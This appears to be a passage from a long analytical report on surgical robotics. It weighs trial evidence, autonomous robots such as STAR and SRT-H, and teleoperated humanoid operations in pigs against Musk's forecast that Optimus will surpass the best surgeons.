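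Intuitive staff took part in the analysis, and only 13 of the 366 studies it covered were randomised trials. In the others, surgeons may have used the robot for healthier patients and open surgery for the most difficult cases, which would make open surgery look worse than it is. The finding that robotic surgery and laparoscopy did not differ in complications is more convincing, since Intuitive would have preferred a difference in the robot's favour.

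Randomised trials have found similar results, with some important exceptions. Geropoulos, Massias and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Randomised Trials Reveal About Robotic Surgery?*, reviewed trials from across general surgery. After repairs of abdominal wall and groin hernias, patients mostly reported the same pain and quality of life whether or not the surgeon had used a robot. For hysterectomy for conditions other than cancer, a meta-analysis of more than a million patients, cited in *Robotic Surgery in Gynecology*, found that patients who had robotic surgery went home 0.14 days (a little over three hours) earlier than those who had laparoscopic surgery, with no difference in complications or deaths.

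The exceptions are mainly operations in narrow spaces beside important nerves. One is removing the rectum, deep in the pelvis, to treat cancer. The first large trial, ROLARR, randomly assigned 471 patients in ten countries to robotic or laparoscopic surgery. Surgeons had to switch to open surgery in 8.1% of the robotic operations and 12.2% of the laparoscopic ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The robotic operations cost about $1,100 more. A later and larger trial, REAL, had a clearer result. *Robotic surgery for rectal cancer in 2026* (Silva-Vaz, Cruz and Tralhão, 2026) reports that REAL followed 1,171 patients at 11 Chinese hospitals. After three years, the cancer had returned in or near the pelvis in 1.6% of robotic patients and 4.0% of laparoscopic patients. The robotic group also had better bladder and sexual function. Slightly more of them were alive, 94.7% compared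 with 93.0%, but this difference may be due to chance.

Surgery for cancer of the gullet is another exception. Geropoulos and colleagues also describe a trial of 203 patients at three Asian hospitals. After six months, 5.8% of patients in the robotic group still had a paralysed vocal nerve, compared with 20% of those whose surgeons used hand-held instruments and a camera. Leaks where the surgeon had joined the gut were more common in the robotic group (11.7% compared with 6%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

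Robots that guide a surgeon's tools in spinal operations have a less certain record. *Robot-assisted technique versus freehand technique for spine surgery* reviews the existing meta-analyses and finds that four out of eight reported fewer complications with a robot, while the other four found no significant difference. Most of the evidence was of low certainty. These results are relevant to Musk's forecast because he has named surgery on his own spine as a future job for Optimus.

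Silva-Vaz and colleagues point out that each of these trials compared expert surgeons using one tool with expert surgeons using another, and that the surgeon's skill has a large effect on the result. The REAL trial accepted only surgeons already experienced with the method, so a hospital that has just bought its first robot should not expect the same benefit.

Even so, the trials are the best available test of Musk's emphasis on precision, because they tested robots that made the surgeon's movements more precise but left the judgement to the surgeon. The added precision helped in tight spaces but made little difference in many routine operations. An autonomous robot might use precision in ways that no surgeon could direct, as Neuralink's robot does. But to beat the best surgeons across most of surgery, Optimus would probably have to gain most of its advantage from recognising anatomy and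 making decisions, which the da Vinci leaves to the surgeon.

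## Experiments in which a robot operated by itself

Researchers have built a few robots that make some of those decisions. The robots have operated on artificial tissue, organs from dead animals and, in a few experiments, live animals. Musk's forecast assumes that a robot can operate without a surgeon at the controls, and these experiments are the most direct evidence on whether one can, although none of the robots was a humanoid.

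### STAR: stitching to a plan

After cutting out a diseased piece of bowel, a surgeon has to sew the two open ends together. The stitches must be even, because the contents of the bowel can leak through any gap into the abdomen. Engineers designed the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, or STAR, for this job. In 2016 an early version stitched the bowel of live pigs, with the bowel fixed in place outside the body. In *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (2022), Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues then used STAR inside the abdomen, where the bowel moves with every breath.

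STAR has two arms, one with a motorised sewing tool and one with cameras. Before it starts, people hang the bowel in position with temporary stitches and attach fluorescent markers to its corners. The markers show up in near-infrared light even through blood. A neural network tracks them and detects the pause between breaths. During the pause, the software measures the surface of the tissue and proposes two plans for placing the stitches. The operator picks one. STAR places a stitch, waits while an assistant clears the loose thread, pulls the stitch tight and measures the tissue again. If the tissue has moved by more than 3 millimetres, the software prompts the operator to start and approve a new plan.

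STAR planned the stitches and sewed them by itself, but people prepared the tissue and marked where to sew. On artificial bowel, it spaced its stitches more consistently than expert surgeons did. Its spacing varied by 26% around the average, compared with 41% for surgeons using a da Vinci robot and 45% for those using hand-held instruments.

The results in four live pigs were more mixed. For safety, the operator now also had to approve each firing of the needle. STAR placed 57 of its 86 stitches correctly on the first attempt, and a person adjusted the position for the other 29. A surgeon who stitched a fifth pig by hand for comparison placed 12 of 21 correctly on the first attempt, so STAR was no worse by that measure. But STAR took 62 minutes on average, while the surgeon took less than 26.

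A week later, the researchers tested the healed joins under pressure. Two of STAR's four joins and the surgeon's join held at the test's limit of 1.2 pounds per square inch, while STAR's other two failed at 0.23 and 0.12. Saeidi and colleagues concluded that STAR could match expert surgeons at making leak-free joins, but results from four pigs and one comparison only weakly support that conclusion.

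### How SRT-H learned to clip and cut

STAR follows rules written by engineers. A newer robot, SRT-H, learned from recordings of people doing the task, a method called imitation learning. Kim, Chen and colleagues, from Johns Hopkins University, Stanford and the company Optosurgical, published the work as *SRT-H* in *Science Robotics* in July 2025. They used a research version of the da Vinci.

SRT-H performs one phase of a cholecystectomy. An artery and a duct that carries bile connect the gallbladder to the rest of the body. The surgeon has to put three clips on each to keep blood and bile from escaping, then cut between the clips. The researchers divided this phase into 17 steps. In one, the robot grasps the gallbladder, in six it places the clips, and in two it cuts. In the other eight, it only moves the tool back to its starting position so that somebody can reload or exchange it.

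*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team made the training recordings, using 34 pig gallbladders removed from the animal with the liver still attached. A person at the console performed each step many times on the same gallbladder before going on to the next. To keep the tissue intact, they used clips that didn't lock and closed the scissors only partway, making the real cut only in the last repetition. The computer recorded video and the position and angle of each instrument 30 times a second. This produced 18,343 short demonstrations, totaling about 20 hours.

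In 5,155 of these demonstrations, the person deliberately started from a mistake, such as a gripper that had missed the gallbladder, then showed how to recover from it. Recovery matters because small errors add up over a long procedure. If a robot succeeded at each of 17 steps 97% of the time and could not correct itself, it would complete all 17 in about 60% of attempts (0.97 to the power of 17). To complete them all 95% of the time, it would need to succeed at each step 99.7% of the time. *SRT-H* (2025), the team's project page, cites this compounding as a reason to build in recovery instead of trying to prevent every mistake.

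According to Hansen and colleagues, the robot learned from two research assistants with no clinical background, whom a surgical resident had trained, and not from surgeons, as ZME Science wrote. One of the assistants recorded 31 of the 34 gallbladders. Some surgical skills can therefore be recorded without taking up surgeons' time, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to train robots cheaply. But the demonstrators were far from being the best surgeons, and a robot that only imitates has no obvious way to acquire judgement that its demonstrators lacked.

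SRT-H consists of two policies. In robotics, a policy is a program that turns what the sensors register into actions. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains how the two work together:

- The high-level policy runs every three seconds. It takes the five latest images from the main camera and produces three outputs: the next step in words, such as "place second clip on left tube", a yes-or-no signal for whether something has gone wrong, and a correction, such as "move right arm to the right". There are 18 possible corrections.
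- The low-level policy receives only one of the two instructions. If the signal is yes it gets the correction, and otherwise it gets the next step. It combines the instruction with images from the main camera and from two small cameras on the instruments, and generates roughly the next two seconds of movement.

If the clip applier closes in on both tubes at once, as it did in one test, the high-level policy switches its signal to yes and issues a correction, and the low-level policy moves the instrument. Three seconds later, the high-level policy checks the new images. Once they look normal, it returns to the original step. Because the instructions are in ordinary language, people can follow what the robot is about to do and overrule it by voice.

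### Eight gallbladders out of eight

Kim and colleagues tested SRT-H on eight pig gallbladders that were not in its training data. It completed all 17 steps on every one without anyone taking over the controls. It corrected itself an average of six times per gallbladder, ZME Science reported. The high-level policy identified the right next step 97% of the time and correctly determined whether a correction was needed 95% of the time. It chose the right correction only 70% of the time, but a wrong one did not make the procedure fail, because another followed within seconds.

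The team also made a preliminary comparison between SRT-H and one expert surgeon. They altered the instruments so that neither would clip or cut anything, which let both work on the same tissue. SRT-H moved its instruments over a shorter distance and more smoothly, but it took nearly 41% longer. The slowness is probably the less serious problem, since a few extra minutes seldom harm a patient and engineers can often speed up a reliable robot. The smoothness is a point in Musk's favour, because the robot surpassed an expert after learning from people who were not surgeons. However, neither measure shows that a patient would have done better.

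Eight successes in a row are also compatible with a robot that fails quite often. If the chance of failure on each gallbladder is p, the chance of eight successes is (1 − p)⁸. This is 5% when p is about 0.31, so the experiment can rule out only failure rates above about 31% with 95% confidence. The true rate may well be far lower. But surgeons injure the main bile duct in fewer than 1% of gallbladder removals, and it would take about 300 consecutive successes to show with the same confidence that a robot's failure rate was below 1%.

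Counting steps instead of gallbladders gives much the same result. SRT-H completed 136 steps without a final failure, which by the same method puts the failure rate per step below about 2.2%. Over a sequence of 17 steps, the upper limit on the chance of failure is again 31%. The calculation also assumes that future gallbladders will resemble the eight in the test, which a hospital could not count on.

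### The parts of the operation that people did

Krieger, the Johns Hopkins engineer who led the work, told the Guardian that it was "really a full procedure", and ZME Science rated the robot Level 4 on the scale of autonomy. The paper's abstract describes the result as "step-level autonomy", which is more accurate. Before SRT-H could begin, people had done the part of the operation that most depends on judgement.

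In a patient, fat and connective tissue cover the duct and the artery. The surgeon has to clear this tissue away until both are plainly visible before it is safe to place a clip. Most of the injuries that Way and colleagues analysed happened because the surgeon mistook one duct for another. In the SRT-H recordings, a person cleared the tissue beforehand. According to Hansen and colleagues, the team also discarded about 10% of the gallbladders because their anatomy was abnormal, for example when the artery crossed the duct or branched.

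With those cases gone, the robot could treat the tubes as "left" and "right". The left one is typically the duct and the right one the artery, but SRT-H did not have to tell them apart, because it put three clips on each and cut both. The most dangerous error in gallbladder surgery was therefore almost impossible in this set-up. A robot operating on patients would need to recognise unusual anatomy, or at least stop when it met some. If patients resembled these pigs, roughly one gallbladder in ten would be unusual.

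The organs came from dead animals, so the robot also did not have to deal with bleeding or with tissue moved by breathing. A third robot arm held the gallbladder upright and a rack supported it from below. In one demonstration the researchers added red dye to imitate blood, and SRT-H still did well although it had never trained on tissue of that colour. This was a useful test of its vision, but the robot did not have to work while blood kept flowing from a cut artery, or stop the bleeding.

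Access was also easier, because the instruments passed through an open frame instead of ports in an abdominal wall. The cameras mounted on the instruments are too bulky for today's ports. People reloaded the clips and changed the tools, as a nurse does in an ordinary da Vinci operation. After the last cut, a surgeon would still have had to peel the gallbladder off the liver, check for bleeding and take the organ out. Kim and colleagues wrote that moving from removed organs to living bodies "brings several challenges".

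### Why training data is scarce

SRT-H needed 17 to 20 hours of recordings, depending on the account, to learn one phase of one operation under fixed conditions. Far more film than that exists, since American surgeons remove more than 700,000 gallbladders a year and often film the operation. But imitation learning also requires kinematic data (the exact position and angle of the instruments at every moment), which a normal film does not contain.

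A da Vinci robot automatically records its own movements, but hand-held instruments do not. Surgeons used hand-held instruments for about three quarters of the minimally invasive abdominal operations in a sample of American hospital patients from 2012 to 2019. Among public datasets, the best-known sets of gallbladder surgery videos have no kinematic data (records of how the instruments moved), and an older set, JIGSAWS, has it only for simple tabletop exercises. Hansen and colleagues call the lack of large, complete datasets "a critical barrier" to autonomous surgery.

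Intuitive probably has more of this data than anyone else. According to Ars Technica's *Experimental surgery performed by AI-driven surgical robot*, Kim, the first author of the SRT-H paper, said he had been "begging" the company for kinematic data and it had refused. He said its leaders were afraid that competitors would use the data to learn how the robot's mechanics work. Kim is the only source here for Intuitive's reasons, but a company that plans to automate its own robots has an obvious interest in keeping the data to itself. Tesla would have the same trouble getting it. Even with the data, Tesla would have to translate the movements of thin instruments that pivot in a port into movements of a humanoid's arms and fingers.

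One way round the problem is to estimate the movements from video. *SurgVIL* (2026) describes an attempt to train surgical robots this way from openly available films. If the method became accurate enough, robots could learn from an enormous archive of footage. So far, though, SurgVIL and a similar method misplace the instrument by 6 to 12 millimetres, as Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) report in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*. That is more than the width of many structures a surgeon has to cut.

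Kim also suggested attaching motion sensors to ordinary surgical tools. A team in Seoul has since done this in the most impressive experiment so far in a living animal.

### A learned policy in live rabbits

Yee and colleagues, of Seoul National University and the company Rosota, built a small device that clips onto the shaft of a hand-held instrument. Its three sensors record the shaft's angle, how far it has gone into the body, and whether the jaws are open. A surgeon then removed the appendix from live rabbits in the usual way, rehearsing the cut several times in each animal before making it. Four rabbits yielded 849 usable demonstrations, or 135 minutes of recordings.

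The team trained a policy on these recordings and ran it on two general-purpose robot arms, which held standard laparoscopic instruments. In September 2026, the team reported results from four other rabbits. In three of them, the robot grasped the appendix, lifted it, brought up the second instrument and cut through the tissue with an electric current, without the surgeon touching the instruments. This took 34.2 seconds in the first rabbit, 16.8 in the second and 14.7 in the third. In the fourth, a safety limit on one arm's joints stopped the robot before it reached any tissue, and people finished the operation by hand. All four animals survived the week of observation.

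As far as the researchers know, this was the first time a learned policy had used electrosurgery in a living animal. Long and colleagues had taken policies from a simulator to a live animal in 2025, but only to hold tissue aside, pick up gauze and place clips. The new experiment was harder because a burn in the wrong place cannot be undone. The software allowed current to flow only if five conditions were met. One was that the jaws had closed, and they were closed in every reading taken during the cuts.

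The surgeon still put the instruments in place, handed over control and pressed a key to start each of four phases. The team had intended a second program to identify the phases from the video, but its labels matched the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time, apparently because the camera's images differed from those used in training. SRT-H's high-level policy did the equivalent task with 97% accuracy, but on removed organs in the laboratory where its team had made the recordings. The Seoul robot could therefore carry out the movements in a living body but could not reliably identify the phase of the operation, and Yee and colleagues state that they do not claim full autonomy.

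The sample is also smaller than SRT-H's. With three successes in four attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as 75% at the same level of confidence. The attempt on the fourth rabbit failed because of the arm's controller, not the policy, though either kind of failure would matter to a patient. Even if that attempt is excluded, three successes in three attempts still allow a failure rate as high as 63%.

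The Seoul team also tested whether training a policy on rabbit cadavers first gave it a head start on live rabbits. It helped when recordings from live rabbits were scarce but made almost no difference with the full set, and Yee and colleagues conclude that a policy for live tissue has to train on live tissue. If that is true in general, SRT-H's 20 hours of recordings would be of limited use in a patient, and robots would need recordings from a great many real operations.

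Before choosing a design, the researchers compared 31 versions in a simulator. They measured how closely each version's movements matched those in the surgeon's recordings and how often it strained dangerously against the opening in the body. Over one series of designs, the match improved steadily, but the share of dangerous runs rose from 6% to 69%. This is probably because a policy can copy every recorded movement well and still react badly once its own small errors have led to a situation that is not in the recordings. The result weakens Diamandis's argument that robots with a shared memory of every operation would be superb surgeons. Besides collecting recordings, engineers would have to let the robot act and see what happened, which they can't do freely on patients.

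### Other autonomous work up to December 2026

Some robots have worked by themselves for much longer than 34 seconds, but at an easier job. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, from September 2026, describes a robot that held and steered the camera through entire kidney removals in live pigs while surgeons operated. Compared with a human assistant, it gave the surgeons a better view and less to worry about. The robot had to keep track of the whole operation, including what the surgeon was doing at each moment, which is the ability that failed in the rabbits. However, mistakes with a camera do little harm because it doesn't cut anything.

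Autonomous robots that operate on patients still work mostly on hard tissue. *AI-driven perioperative risk stratification and complication management in craniomaxillofacial surgery* describes a robot that places dental implants. It plans the position and depth of each implant from a scan, tracks small movements of the patient's head, drills the holes and inserts the implants by itself. In spinal surgery, a research robot has cut away part of a vertebra on its own, but only in cadavers. *Robot-assisted spinal surgery* calls the autonomous tasks in this field "narrow, structured, and supervised".

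*Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a systematic review from August 2026, found no surgical robot at Level 4 or 5 in clinical use. Two months later, *From the operating room to the cloud* still described the evidence for autonomous surgery as mostly preclinical, meaning it comes from laboratories and animals. Neither review reports a robot that learned to operate on soft tissue and then did so by itself in a patient. A company could have unpublished results, but it would have little reason to hide such a success for long.

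### When researchers expect to treat patients

The people who build these robots are optimistic about them, but not about Musk's three-year timeline. Krieger called SRT-H "a proof of concept", and the team plans to train it on more kinds of operation. Nuha Yassin, who leads on robotic surgery at the Royal College of Surgeons of England, said the next step was to work out how to move safely to a pilot study in people. John McGrath, who chairs NHS England's robotics steering committee, thought clinical use was still years away.

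Pierre Dupont, who develops robotic heart catheters at Boston Children's Hospital, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Dr. Robot will see you now?* that surgeons know from experience how hard they can squeeze soft tissue without damaging it and how deep to place a needle. Engineers find such knowledge hard to model, he said. He expects catheter procedures on the heart and blood vessels to be automated sooner than abdominal surgery because their geometry is simpler. He also wants a robot to recognise when a case is beyond it, which he described as an unsolved research problem. He said of surgery with no clinician involved, "We don't have to worry about that question yet."

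The researchers made these comments in the summer of 2025, before the rabbit experiment. AI has improved a great deal since then, so they may turn out to have been too cautious. But STAR was stitching live pigs in 2016, and ten years later the field has not moved on to patients' bowels, so success in animals has not led quickly to treatment.

The SRT-H team estimated that such a robot could operate on people within the decade, according to New Atlas. That could mean by 2030 or by 2035. Even 2030 is about a year after Musk's first deadline for Optimus to outperform the best surgeons, and the team's estimate is only for when a robot could begin treating patients.

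## Humanoid robots in the operating room

STAR, SRT-H and the robot that operated on rabbits in Seoul were all sets of mechanical arms. Musk expects a humanoid robot to perform surgery, and the evidence for that is newer and more limited. Most of it comes from three studies that appeared between October 2025 and July 2026. In each, a person controlled every movement the robot made. All three studies used the G1, a small general-purpose humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, rather than Optimus.

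### Rings and pegs

A da Vinci works with its own motorised instruments, but engineers and surgeons at UC San Diego wanted a humanoid to use instruments designed for human hands. *LapSurgie* (Liang, Liang et al., 2025) describes how they equipped a G1 with hand-held forceps whose tip bends when the user bends the handle. A custom mount, rather than robotic fingers, held each instrument at the end of the arm, and a small motor opened and closed its jaws. The operator wore a headset with a 3D picture and moved two handles from a da Vinci research kit.

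The port is what makes this difficult. A laparoscopic instrument has to pivot at the point where it passes through the abdominal wall, or it will strain the wound. The mechanism of a da Vinci arm keeps that point fixed. A G1's arm can move freely, so software has to maintain the pivot by calculation. It locates the port with a camera, using printed markers that people place nearby. Because the shaft is straight, the tip must lie on a line that runs from the joint in the handle through the port:

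tip = joint + (L / d) × (port − joint)

L is the length of the shaft from the joint to the tip, and d is the distance from the joint to the port. The software calculates where the robot's wrist has to be to put the tip where the operator wants it. An error in the port's position is multiplied by about L / d at the tip. When half the shaft is inside the body, L / d is 2, so if the software misplaces the port by 1 millimetre, the tip will be about 2 millimetres off.

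To test the system, the team had twelve novices and two surgeons move two rubber rings between four pegs, passing each ring from one instrument to the other on the way. They did this eight times with the humanoid, eight with the da Vinci research kit and eight with the bending forceps in their own hands. The researchers gave penalty points for mistakes, from two for a failed grasp to five for a dropped ring.

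The novices averaged 5.5 penalty points with the humanoid, 5.0 with the research kit and 7.9 by hand. Each attempt took 89 seconds with the humanoid, compared with 45 with the research kit. The two surgeons made their fewest errors with the humanoid, but with only two people that could easily be chance. The paper concludes that the humanoid significantly outperformed manual operation, although the difference in errors was not significant for either group in its own tests.

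A bigger problem with the comparison with human hands is that the people were using unfamiliar bending forceps, a kind of instrument the paper describes as "very difficult to use without extensive training". Most laparoscopic instruments are straight, so outperforming these people does not show that a humanoid can outperform a surgeon using the usual instruments.

### Holding the camera in a cadaver

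*Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery* (Cho, Mangulabnan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Johns Hopkins University, describes a G1 doing a simpler job in a more confined place. The robot held the camera while an experienced surgeon operated on a cadaver's sphenoid sinus, deep behind the nose. The team secured the robot to a chair so only its upper body could move, and attached a standard endoscope to its right arm with a 3D-printed adapter. A researcher in a mixed-reality headset steered the arm with hand-held controllers.

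Cho and colleagues chose teleoperation because they wanted to know whether the robot's body was suitable before anyone invested heavily in software to run it autonomously. It was suitable in some respects, as the surgeon completed the procedure and the picture stayed free of drift and tremor. The assessment is based on a half-hour interview with that one surgeon, who called the robot's performance "better than what I expected, but nowhere near the quality" of a human's.

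The robot sometimes pressed the endoscope against the surrounding tissue hard enough to distort the picture, which the surgeon said would put a live patient at risk. The controllers gave the operator no sense of touch, and Cho and colleagues could not tell whether the robot, the controls or the operator's inexperience caused the problem. The endoscope also occupied the middle of the narrow passage, where the surgeon needed room for instruments, while human assistants keep it at the edge. A different mount or position might at least partly solve this.

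The surgeon's main safety concern was what happens when the robot fails, and he or she wanted it to give a warning before a fault and withdraw from the patient in a controlled way. The surgeon and operator also had to agree on terms for directions, since doctors describe them relative to the patient, and they needed practice sessions before they worked together well.

### Two live pigs

The San Diego group then moved on to live animals. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, *Nature*, 8 July 2026) reports two cholecystectomies that a surgeon performed by controlling a G1. The study's laboratory tests help explain the trouble the team had in the operating room.

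The robot's instrument lagged about 156 milliseconds behind the operator's hand, slightly over the 150 that earlier research suggests as a limit for surgical robots. Precision was a greater weakness. On preset paths, the tip of the instrument strayed about 1.3 millimetres from a straight line and about 10.4 millimetres from a circle 80 millimetres across. Surgical robots in hospitals are accurate to about 1 millimetre. Liang and colleagues attribute the imprecision mainly to the dimensions of the forceps, which they had to measure themselves because the manufacturer does not publish them, and to small errors in locating the port.

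The robot drew poor circles but could still dissect around a bile duct, probably because a surgeon watching the screen can correct such errors continuously. A robot operating alone would have to make the same corrections from the camera image.

The researchers also repeated the ring exercise with 18 people, apparently including the original novices, since the novices' scores are identical in both papers. Then 13 people with medical training did a standard exercise for laparoscopic surgeons, moving six objects across a pegboard and back. This time the researchers compared the humanoid with a da Vinci Xi, a commercial model, instead of the research kit.

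| Average result | Bending forceps by hand | Humanoid | Da Vinci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rings: penalty points | 7.0 | 4.5 | 4.6 (research kit) |
| Rings: time | 64 seconds | 75 seconds | 43 seconds (research kit) |
| Pegboard: time | 878 seconds | 560 seconds | 118 seconds (Xi) |
| Pegboard: score out of 100 for speed and few drops | 70 | 85 | 98 (Xi) |

The humanoid was as accurate as the research kit but far behind the commercial machine. On the pegboard, people took nearly five times as long with the humanoid as with the Xi and made nearly five times as many errors. Even the five senior surgeons needed 273 seconds with the humanoid and 78 with the Xi. They needed 450 seconds by hand, although the exercise normally has a limit of 300, so the bending forceps again made the result understate how well surgeons work by hand.

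People did all the preparation for the operations. A veterinarian anaesthetised the pigs, and surgeons made the cuts and placed four ports. The team attached boards with printed markers to the ports so that the camera in the robot's head could locate them, then positioned the robot at the table, where a harness secured it as a precaution. One senior surgeon, identified in Cockerill's *World First* (2026) as Ryan Broderick, sat at the console for both operations. At the table, another senior surgeon or a clinical fellow held the camera, pulled tissue aside and adjusted the instruments.

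Accounts differ on how many robots took part. According to UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*, one humanoid worked with a human assistant in the first operation, and two humanoids worked side by side in the second. Most news reports repeat this. But Liang and colleagues write in their paper that the second humanoid held the camera and tissue only briefly, during the first operation, and that a person did most of the assisting in both. The paper is more detailed and probably more reliable.

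The humanoid did not perform the whole operation, even under a surgeon's control. It had no clip applier that fitted its mounts, so the team moved one of its arms out of the way and closed off the duct and artery with ordinary laparoscopic instruments. The surgeon then used the robot again to separate the gallbladder from the liver. SRT-H, by contrast, placed the clips after people had cleared the tissue. In San Diego, the surgeon used the humanoid to clear the tissue.

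| | First pig | Second pig |
|---|---|---|
| Time at the console, in minutes and seconds | 56:15 | 31:59 |
| From starting the robot to the first dissection | 4:31 | 2:12 |
| From the first dissection to a clear view of the duct and artery | 15:42 | 6:19 |
| From the clear view to the end of clipping | 4:04 | 3:19 |
| Separating the gallbladder from the liver | 31:58 | 23:08 |
| Times the team positioned or recalibrated the robot | 8 | 4 |
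| Pauses of more than three minutes | 2 | 3 |
| Pauses of less than a minute | 7 | 4 |

The console times, which look respectable, leave out the long pauses, and UC San Diego acknowledged that the operations took much longer than with a specialised robot. In the first case, the total includes the four minutes of clipping by hand. In the second case, the four steps add up to three minutes more than the total, so at least one of the figures must be wrong or measure something different.

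The interruptions had several causes. The robot's arms had too little reach and strength, so people had to keep repositioning the robot. The pig's breathing moved the ports, the robot's base drifted slightly, and the system sometimes overheated. During the second operation, a little bile spilled and the liver bled, and the team controlled both with suction and electric current. The surgeons never had to abandon the robot for conventional surgery. Four members of the surgical team rated the robot's readiness for clinical use at 2.5 out of 5 on average.

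Sterility is another obstacle. The team covered the robot's arms with gloves, which would not be enough for a human patient. Hospitals sterilise reusable instruments with steam in an autoclave, and commercial humanoids have no parts that can go in one. Drapes would help, but they could interfere with the robot's sensors or calibration.

The surgeon spent 43% less time at the console in the second operation than in the first, which may be because the team had learned from the first or because the second pig was easier to operate on. Shanglei Liu, a surgeon on the team, told Cockerill that the project had taken nine months from conception to surgery, whereas the first surgical robots had needed decades to reach live pigs. He expects further progress to be "exponentially faster" too. But the project was quick partly because it built on those decades of work, borrowing the da Vinci's control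 handles, its arrangement of ports and the general method of operating from a console.

### The argument for a human shape

The simplest argument for humanoids is their low price. A basic G1 starts at about $13,500, according to The Next Web's *Humanoid robots just removed organs from live animals for the first time*, and one with dexterous hands can cost more than $67,000. A da Vinci costs between half a million and several million dollars. The gap would probably shrink if a company sold humanoids for surgery. Liang and colleagues point out that humanoids may be cheaper partly because their makers have not faced the same regulation and liability. The San Diego operations also needed a console, a surgical camera and custom mounts, none of which come with a G1.

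Humanoids are also small and easy to move. The G1 weighs about 60 pounds (27 kilograms), compared with about 1,800 pounds (820 kilograms) for a specialised system. Broderick told ABC News that the robot fitted into the space where a human assistant normally stands (*Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time*, 2026). Liu imagines surgeons using such robots on ships and in villages.

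A teleoperated humanoid would solve only part of the problem for a village without a surgeon. Each operation on a pig needed two people trained in laparoscopic surgery, one at the console and one at the table, as well as engineers to recalibrate the robot. A remote surgeon could work the console, but the village would still need skilled people to place the ports and take over if the robot failed. Distance would also add to a delay that was already slightly too long with the console nearby.

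The claim that humanoids can use ordinary tools is only partly true so far. The forceps in the San Diego studies were commercial products made for human hands, but they were an unusual type and needed custom mounts. The people who worked with the robot on the pigs asked for better compatibility with standard laparoscopic instruments. This looks like a solvable engineering problem, and a robot with good enough fingers might not need mounts.

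The most ambitious argument is about training data. Michael Yip, the engineer who leads the San Diego group, made it in *Science Robotics* in July 2025, and UC San Diego's *The Robot Will See You Now* summarises it. AI has improved industrial and humanoid robots quickly, but surgical robots have hardly benefited. Recording enough operations on them would take too much labour and money, and would also raise concerns about patients' privacy. Yip argues that surgical robots with arms and hands like those of industrial humanoids could use the AI models that companies train on industrial work, and would then need far less surgical data.

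Yip's argument addresses the shortage of data that holds back SRT-H's successors, and it suits Tesla, which plans to build humanoids for general work. But a robot may not learn much about surgery from other jobs. Factory recordings might teach it to coordinate two arms, recognise objects and recover from a failed grasp, but they contain nothing about living tissue, which bleeds, tears and hides other structures. In the rabbit experiments in Seoul, recordings of the same operation on dead animals added almost nothing to a full set from live ones, so recordings of people packing boxes will probably add even less. Yip himself expects humanoids to help with the shortage of health workers eventually, but not soon.

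### The argument for purpose-built machines

A specialised surgical robot has a heavy base and arms built to keep the pivot at the port. The G1 needed software, markers and repeated calibration to keep the pivot there, and did so less well. The 27-kilogram G1 is easy to carry, but it is also easier to push out of position than an 820-kilogram surgical robot.

The da Vinci also has motors that bend its instruments inside the patient. The San Diego forceps bend only when the robot turns its wrist, and the tip moves two degrees for every degree at the handle. Turning the wrist uses up some of the arm's limited range, and the two-to-one ratio doubles any error in the angle. A company could build motorised instruments for a humanoid, but it would lose part of the benefit of using tools made for people.

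Members of the San Diego team disagree about the humanoid's precision. Liu said in the university's announcement that a humanoid under a surgeon's control was "just as precise" as a specialised robot. Yip said in *Beyond da Vinci* (Oitzman, 2026) that a humanoid is "an expert at nothing" and would not be as accurate as a da Vinci, although it was accurate enough to finish the operation. The bench tests and the pegboard results support Yip's view.

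Some of the G1's faults come from its size rather than its human shape. Liang and colleagues give its arm span as about 450 millimetres, compared with 1.6 to 1.8 metres for an adult. For a robot about 1.5 metres tall, that figure is more likely the reach of one arm, so the real difference is probably smaller. But Yip also called the short arms the main limitation, and the team recommends trying adult-sized humanoids. Optimus is closer to that size, so it would probably have less trouble reaching across a patient, though the pivot, calibration and sterility would still be problems.

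Humanoids may be more useful for assisting surgeons than for replacing them. The surgeon in the Johns Hopkins study liked the idea of a robot that passes instruments, and Cho and colleagues expect humanoids to complement specialised robots instead of competing with them. A human shape is an advantage for fetching, carrying and cleaning up, because those jobs involve walking around a room designed for people and do not require submillimetre precision.

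That work has already become partly autonomous. In *RoboAssist*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) programmed a G1 with dexterous hands to fetch and hand over supplies in simulated operations. The software keeps one list of what the surgeon appears to be doing and another of the robot's tasks. It can prepare for a predicted step, but it delivers instruments or gauze only after it detects visual or audio evidence that the surgeon is ready, such as the end of skin disinfection. If the surgeon asks for something else, the software replaces only the affected part of the plan. The robot slows down as it approaches the surgeon's working area and stops at the boundary unless it is handing something over. No patient was involved, and the robot did not touch any tissue.

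### What the humanoid experiments mean for Musk's forecast

The pig operations support one part of the forecast, that a humanoid robot can do delicate work inside a living body. Before 2026 it was reasonable to doubt even that. The operations also make low-cost hardware more plausible, because the G1 is a mass-market robot and better engineering could probably reduce most of its faults. But two successful operations are too few to show that the robot is safe. By the same calculation as for SRT-H, they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%.

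They provide no evidence that a humanoid can operate without a surgeon. Broderick recognised the anatomy, decided where to cut and corrected the robot's errors. The robots that have performed surgical steps autonomously in live animals were not humanoids. One example is the purpose-built Sentire, described in *The Surgeon's Third Hand* (CUHK in Touch, 2025). Yip hopes that engineers will eventually be able to copy an autonomous procedure from a da Vinci to a humanoid. If that works, Optimus could use skills that other robots learned first, but so could any other robot, and the human shape would not be what made autonomous surgery possible.

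None of the studies compared a humanoid with the best surgeons at their normal work. The fairest available comparison is with senior surgeons using a da Vinci, and the humanoid was clearly worse. The studies have no bearing on whether Tesla can build more robot surgeons than there are human ones. *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* (2026), from the American College of Surgeons, reports that the researchers think clinical use is still years away. That estimate is for humanoids controlled by a surgeon, a much easier goal than Musk's.

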